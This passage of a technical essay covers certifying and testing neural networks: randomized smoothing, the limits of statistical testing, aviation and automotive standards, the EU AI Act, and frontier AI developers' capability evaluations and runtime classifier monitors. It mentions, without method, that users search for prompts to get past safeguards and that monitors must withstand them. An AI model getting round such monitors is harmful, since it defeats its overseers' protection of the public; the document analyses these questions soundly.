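Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If all other classes together count as the runner-up, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The proof considers the base classifier for which an attack would work best. That classifier divides the images with a flat boundary, at a right angle to the direction of the attack. Moving the image a distance d towards the boundary reduces the probability of the original class from p_A to

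Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

This stays above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), so the label can't change within that distance. The argument holds for any f, including a network of any size.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so a program runs f on many noisy copies of the image and computes a lower confidence bound on p_A. If this bound is not above one half, the program abstains. Otherwise it returns the class and the radius. With an allowed error probability of 0.1%, the largest possible radius, reached when all copies get the same class, is about 2.46σ for 1,000 copies and 3.81σ for 100,000. Using a hundred times as many copies therefore extends the maximum radius by only about half.

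Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet, with distances measured on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1:

| Radius | σ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one value by 255 brightness steps or 1,000 values by about 8 steps each. But a typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by two steps moves the image a distance of about 3.04. At that radius, certified accuracy is only about 12%. Smoothing is therefore a poor substitute for a proof when the specification limits the change to each pixel separately.

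The guarantee also applies only to g, so a certificate for g does not resolve an "unknown" result for f or help a developer who deploys f. Deploying g means running f many times for every decision. At 3 milliseconds per run, processing 100,000 noisy copies of the input takes five minutes, which is far too slow for a vehicle. The system also needs a fallback for when the program abstains.

### Random inputs and chosen inputs

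Supporters of statistical evidence argue that proof is often a stricter standard than the application needs. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in front of a self-driving car. The network will almost certainly make some mistakes, so a verifier's "violated" result doesn't help the manufacturer decide whether the car is safe enough. Safety targets are usually stated as failure rates, and Baluta and colleagues argue that many applications can tolerate a small, controllable chance of failure.

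Another argument for sampling is that a random sample of real, labelled scenes measures the error rate passengers would experience, which robustness proofs do not. Statistical evidence can therefore be more relevant to estimating that rate than any number of local proofs.

The argument fails when someone chooses the inputs. Suppose a classifier adds up 3,072 pixel values with equal weights, and each value may change by at most δ. An attacker who lowers every value by δ reduces the total by 3,072δ. Uniform random changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about 32δ. If a drop of 1,536δ is enough to change the label, the attacker succeeds, but the share of allowed inputs that change the label is below 10^−166. Plain sampling would practically never find one. Splitting would probably report zero too, since Webb and colleagues stop at about 10^−109 in one of their experiments.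 They acknowledge that their method may not be appropriate against an effective adversary.

Random sampling gives some information about resistance to attack. For 38 networks, Baluta and colleagues measured the largest radius around an image at which violations were still rare among random samples. They compared it with the smallest radius at which a gradient attack succeeded. The correlation was 0.86 on average, though only 0.58 for one of the ImageNet networks. The measure may help to rank networks, but it can't replace an attack or a proof, because an image can have a high rank and still have a counterexample well inside the sampled radius.

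Language models face both random and deliberately chosen inputs. Sampling can be used even when a model's answers are random, because it treats the model as a black box, but the samples must be independent. If a chatbot's replies depend on earlier messages, each sample has to be a whole conversation. If 30,000 typical conversations contain no dangerous answer, the developer can claim that fewer than one in 10,000 conversations will contain one. At ten million conversations a day, that still allows up to 1,000 with dangerous answers. If the person or program checking the answers notices only half of the dangerous ones, the limit doubles. Once users start searching for prompts that get past the safeguards, the tested conversations no longer represent those the model receives.

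### Why testing can't establish very low rates

Some failures are acceptable only at low rates, such as one in a billion hours of operation. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still take about 340 years. Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year.

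Simulation can cover the hours faster, but then the claim depends on how well the simulator reproduces the world. If the simulator leaves out one hazardous situation that occurs once in a million hours, a system can score perfectly in simulation and still fail a thousand times more often than the target allows. A large fleet can collect billions of real hours, but only after people have started to rely on the system, so this data can support a later decision to expand its use but not the first decision to deploy it.

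Multiplying the failure rates of redundant systems doesn't avoid the problem. Two systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent and each failure lasted an hour. Showing that the failures are independent to this degree would take about as much testing as measuring the joint failure rate directly.

Bayesian statistics gives a more intuitive form of the limit. A developer who has no prior reason to prefer one failure rate to another, and who has seen t hours without a failure, should expect the system to run for a further T hours without failing with probability

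t/(t + T)

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 failure-free hours is only 50%. A developer who wants 99% confidence in the next 10,000 hours first needs almost a million failure-free hours.

### What prior evidence can add

The Bayesian reply is that a developer often does have prior evidence. Suppose there is a probability θ, before testing, that the network never fails under the test distribution. Nothing is known about the failure rate if it does fail. After n samples without a failure, the probability that the next input fails is at most

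(1 − θ)/(θ · e · n)

where e is about 2.718. The bound follows from Bayes' rule. A network with failure rate p passes the test and then fails on the next input with probability p(1 − p)^n, which is never more than 1/(e · n). A perfect network always passes, so the probability of passing is at least θ.

With θ at 99% and 30,000 samples, the bound is about one in 8 million. Reaching one in a billion takes about 3.7 million samples instead of 3 billion. Prior evidence can reduce the testing by a factor of several hundred, but the developer needs to justify θ with evidence that doesn't come from the same tests. A proof can serve as this evidence even if the verifier may contain a bug. Retraining the network invalidates both the proof and the test results.

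Results on similar queries could provide θ even when the verifier returns "unknown". Of the 650 queries that SuperSimple left open on eight of the 2026 benchmarks, 98.6% hold. If a new query resembled those 650, 30,000 good samples would bound the chance of failure on the next input at about one in 6 million. On SoundnessBench, which has hidden counterexamples, at most 8% of the open queries hold, and with θ at 8% the same 30,000 samples give a bound of only about one in 7,000. A reviewer who doesn't trust the supplier therefore has no basis for a high θ, and the prior evidence doesn't reduce the testing.

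## What standards, regulators and AI developers require now

None of the main standards and laws for neural networks requires a proof of every safety property. Most accept tests and a documented argument, and require more evidence where a failure could do more harm. An "unknown" from a verifier therefore rarely blocks deployment by itself. The European aviation regulator does not yet accept neural networks in the most critical functions, even with a proof.

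### Assurance levels and the one-in-a-billion target

Aviation engineers begin with what would happen if a function failed. The severity of the worst outcome determines how rare the failure must be. It also determines an assurance level, which sets how rigorously developers must build and check the software and hardware. For large aeroplanes, the usual values are:

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
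|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor, such as a slight inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 | D |

Engineers calculate the failure rate of a whole function from the failure rates of its physical parts, such as pumps and sensors. They do not give software a failure rate because nobody could test it for the billions of hours needed. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, instead requires developers to meet more objectives at higher levels, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A.

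Aviation has long accepted life-critical software without a complete proof or a measured failure rate, relying instead on a process in which people can trace the code to written requirements. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), there is no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft due to a failure in software certified under DO-178. That record depends on what counts as a software failure, because in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software largely did what its faulty requirements specified.

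Neural networks don't fit this process. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can give 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement either. A formal proof could fill part of this gap, but regulators have so far relied mostly on data and tests.

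### What EASA expects as evidence

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It is guidance and not law, but EASA uses it to set conditions for individual projects. The paper lists objectives, each with an "anticipated means of compliance", meaning the kind of evidence EASA expects to accept.

Two objectives in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* come close to requiring local robustness. The applicant should verify that the trained model is stable under disturbances such as sensor noise and robust in adverse conditions such as snow or fog. The guidance anticipates test cases for both, including rare and extreme ones. It calls formal methods "promising" for robustness but adds that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". An applicant whose verifier returns "unknown"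 can therefore still comply by testing.

EASA also suggests using formal tools as falsifiers. The applicant could search for adversarial inputs, add them to the training data and retrain. This suits a verifier that finds many violations but few proofs. However, EASA warns that going back to training may invalidate the test data, so the applicant may need a new, independent test set. The same problem arises when a developer retrains until a network passes a statistical test.

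Formal methods have a larger role after training. Engineers convert the trained network into a version that runs on the aircraft's computer, and the applicant must show that the conversion did not harm the network's properties. EASA writes that specific methods, such as formal methods, are "expected to be necessary" for this. The applicant must also assess differences between the training platform and the aircraft's computer, including their mathematical libraries.

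Strictness is sensible here because a proof for the trained network may not hold for the converted one. EASA's list of allowable optimisations includes Winograd algorithms for convolution, provided the applicant foresees no effect on behaviour. Jia and Rinard found the most violations of proved properties with Winograd convolution, all on images with almost no margin. Ordinary test data would probably not reveal such errors. EASA also mentions the option of running the same test set on both versions, but matching results would be weak evidence that a proof still holds after conversion.

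In its guidance, EASA asks for verification against requirements and recommends testing as the method. Christensen and colleagues read its objectives more strictly, as requiring verification against a formal specification. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* also finds that regulators give no guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet the objectives. An applicant who wants credit for a proof therefore has to agree with EASA on the verifier, the time limit and the treatment of open queries.

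EASA will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning parts contain no level A or B items, according to its AI programme manager, whom Bezzecchi and colleagues quote. For less critical systems, EASA expects additional safety measures if the applicant cannot fully explain the model's internal logic. Because EASA denies by default according to severity, it would refuse a level A network even if every query succeeded, but might accept a level C network even if many queries timed out.

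### ForMuLA and the bearing-life estimator

In the ForMuLA project, which reported in April 2023, EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace tested what formal methods could contribute. Their example was a convolutional network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Maintenance crews on the ground use the estimate, so a wrong answer is less urgent than in a flight-control system. Collins has also supplied three such networks to the verification competition. Ladner and colleagues say it wanted to give tool developers a realistic aviation case.

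One requirement was stability: a small disturbance in the input should not change the estimate much. Another was monotonicity, which roughly means that the estimated life should not rise as signs of wear get worse. Engineers want both properties to hold for all realistic inputs, but verifiers could not handle that directly. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, therefore worked as follows:

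1. Replace each global property with local properties around the points of the test dataset.
2. Write each local property as linear constraints.
3. Try to prove it with abstract interpretation, the family of bounding methods that includes interval propagation.
4. Use simulation to search for counterexamples, which makes the analysis more complete.

If the bounds are too loose and the simulation finds no violation, the property remains unproven and unrefuted. Even if every local query succeeds, the proofs cover only neighbourhoods of test points. Kirov and colleagues leave bounding the error from replacing a global property with local ones to future work, so the quality of the test data still matters, as it does for statistical evidence.

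EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* sets no rule for approving a network with open properties. The report is meant to show what is possible and does not recommend specific methods or tools. The project combined formal methods with statistical techniques, and EASA names scalability as the main obstacle to wider use. ForMuLA is good evidence that formal methods can contribute to certification, but the evidence comes from a small network in a relatively forgiving application.

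### Getting credit for a proof under DO-333

DO-333, published in 2011, is the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C. It lets developers use proofs to satisfy some objectives that they would otherwise meet by review or testing. For example, FAS's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) describes how to claim credit for the code that runs on the aircraft. However, Collins Aerospace (2019) told its engineers that formal methods eliminate "some, but not all" testing.

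DO-333 accepts only sound methods and requires developers to justify the assumptions behind each analysis. A tool like SobolBox, which infers "unsat" from samples, would not qualify. If a verifier assumes real-number arithmetic, the developer would need to show that rounding on the aircraft's computer cannot invalidate the result. False alarms are acceptable because they waste effort but do not endanger anyone. A developer gets no certification credit for an "unknown" and has to satisfy the objective another way.

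Developers also need a reason to trust the verifier. EASA (2026) suggests a rule for AI-based tools that would suit verifiers too. A tool needs qualification, the formal process for showing that it is reliable, if people rely on its unchecked outputs in safety-related work, but it may not if somebody fully and independently checks its outputs. A small proof checker that has been proved correct could therefore spare a developer from qualifying a verifier with 20,000 lines of code.

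### The unfinished standard for machine learning in aircraft

A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on an aviation standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) confirms that the standard was still a draft on 2 October.

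The draft covers networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. It goes no higher than level C, so developers cannot use it for functions that need level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for those levels.

According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which is close to a rule based on statistical evidence. The committee also treats a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, with no category in between, so the applicant and the authority have to resolve an "unknown" before approval. A qualified model may still have open problem reports, but these record known defects and so don't cover a property that is merely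 unproved.

The first version also leaves out information security. This is a serious gap for any system whose inputs an attacker can influence, given the limits of sampling.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) shows how engineers are preparing for the standard. The developers set thresholds for the network's performance metrics and check them with confidence intervals obtained by bootstrapping, which means resampling the test results many times with replacement and measuring how much each metric varies. This is reasonable for the average error in estimated weight, but not for rare failures. If 30,000 tests contain no failures, every bootstrap sample also contains none, so the interval for the failure rate contains only zero, when the correct 95% upper bound is about one failure in 10,000.

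### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications. The first is a Collins function that uses a small neural network, in place of a slower algorithm, to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function needs only level D because the pilot can ignore the advice. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then agreed on a method of compliance for that case.

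For future applications, the FAA wants developers to write requirements for properties that include the model's expected error, the confidence level of its output and its sensitivity to input changes. The first two are statistical. A verifier could bound the third, but the FAA's description includes no requirement for a proof. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that ED-324 concentrates on the development process and gives too little attention to the model installed on the aircraft. That concern seems justified, since a careful process can still produce a network with a dangerous error.

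Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, proposed that developers could treat a network at level D as a black box and test it. A simple network with a few well-defined sensor inputs could qualify for any level, even A, if the developer justified the claim that it had no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Camera-based networks could not yet meet these conditions. This proposal comes closer to requiring a proof than the other aviation proposals, but a developer whose verifier returned "unknown" could still rely on mathematical reasoning or dense testing. EASA is stricter for simple networks because its ceiling is level C.

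### Monitors as a way around the ceiling

ASTM F3269, the industry standard for runtime assurance, places the burden of proof on the monitor and the fallback instead of the network, so an inconclusive result about the network does not by itself prevent deployment.

ED-324 will cover nothing above level C, but a network could still contribute to a function whose failure would be catastrophic. Under SAE's ARP4754, developers can build one part of such a function to level A and an independent part to a level as low as C, provided that an error in the second part cannot cause the catastrophe by itself. A level A monitor and fallback could then supervise a level C network.

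The hard part is showing that the monitor is independent of the network. EASA does not lower a network's level merely because it is part of a larger system. If the monitor and the network share a camera, for example, they are not independent and the case for level C fails.

### The EU AI Act and aviation's new rules

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article names technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. It does not mention formal proof and sets no failure rate. A developer whose verifier returns "unknown" may therefore rely on tests, a fallback or both, but must explain why the level reached is appropriate.

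The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own safety laws, but the EU has to take the article's requirements into account when it updates those laws. On 10 November 2025, EASA responded to this part of the Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which form a general framework. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In September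 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described EASA as still moving towards such domain-specific requirements.

EASA also published a proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and operations where the human user may be remote or absent. When nobody is present to serve as the fallback, these systems will depend much more on automatic monitors or on evidence about the network itself.

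### Robustness methods and road vehicles

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the international standard most directly about neural network verification. It explains how to use formal methods to assess robustness, including how to express properties such as stability so that a tool can check them. It does not set a minimum radius or a minimum share of proved queries, so a developer could follow it carefully and still have a network whose properties are mostly unproved. The decision about deployment has to come from another standard, a regulator or a customer. The standard's companion document, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, describes statistical and empirical methods alongside formal ones.

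ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in cars, was published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which is faster to produce and more provisional than a full ISO standard. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI system from the hazards of the vehicle. They then build a safety case, a structured set of claims with evidence for each, to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

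Suppose a developer claims that fog will not make a braking system miss a pedestrian, and the verifier times out. The developer could support the claim with tests in fog and a radar monitor, or withdraw it and forbid automated driving in fog. An assessor then judges whether the argument holds. This flexibility is useful because nobody can write a complete formal specification of the task. But it also lets a persuasive developer convince the assessor to overlook a failed proof, so a good safety case has to list the failed attempts and the evidence used instead.

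### When an evaluation cannot rule out a danger

Developers of large general-purpose models face a similar decision, but with no prospect of a proof. They evaluate whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help a novice build a biological weapon. These evaluations can miss a capability if the evaluators don't find the best way to prompt the model, or overstate it if the tasks are easier than the real thing.

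In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3. The company could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that Opus 4 could do this. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet.

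Anthropic's policy at the time required it to treat a model as having crossed a danger threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below that threshold. The burden of proof was the same as under default deny, but Anthropic still released the model. Because the result was inconclusive, it added better protection against theft of the weights and a runtime monitor, made up of classifiers that check conversations in real time and block dangerous answers.

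This approach works only if the safeguards withstand users who try to get around them. It is still better than releasing the model without safeguards, because wrongly blocking an answer does far less harm than missing a danger that could kill many people.

OpenAI has made similar decisions under its Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, which required additional safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold. An internal advisory group assesses the evidence and the company's leadership decides, so the outcome depends heavily on what they judge sufficient to rule out a danger.

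Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework builds a margin into testing by setting alert thresholds that a model should reach before it reaches a critical capability level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The company judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. DeepMind therefore responds to an alert by investigating further first, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards while the result was still uncertain. A margin helps only if capabilities grow slowly enough between tests for the company to react.

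Anthropic changed its approach in version 3 of its policy, in February 2026, explaining that capability thresholds were more ambiguous than expected and that evaluations often could not settle whether a model had crossed one. The new policy puts more weight on published reports in which the company argues how large the overall risk is and how its safeguards reduce it. Anthropic also dropped its earlier promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. These changes move the policy closer to a safety case, which can reflect ambiguous results more accurately than a yes-or-no threshold, but they give outsiders a less definite commitment to hold the company to.

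### Which rule each text comes closest to

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Role of proof | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, with Issue 03 proposed | Optional for robustness, expected when checking the converted network | Statistical evidence up to level C, refusal at A and B |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | Optional | Statistical evidence up to level C |
| DO-333 | Published in 2011 | Earns credit towards certification | None, since other evidence can replace a proof |
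| ASTM F3269 | Published, voluntary | Needed for the trusted parts, not the network | Monitor and fallback |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in 2023, voluntary | The subject of the standard, with no pass mark | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024, voluntary | One possible kind of evidence | Any of the three, if the safety case supports it |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with high-risk duties delayed to 2027 and 2028 | Not mentioned | Developer's choice, with backup plans as an example |
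| AI developers' frameworks | Company policies | Not available | Mostly monitors and other safeguards |

The strictest rule in the table, EASA's refusal at levels A and B, does not depend on a verifier's result. Below those levels, EASA's objectives do not specify how long a verifier must run, whether a second tool is necessary after a timeout, or how many queries may remain unresolved. They also do not distinguish a property that a verifier failed to prove from one that nobody tried to verify. Two applicants with the same network could therefore submit the same test results even if one had seen thousands of timeouts and the other had never run a verifier.
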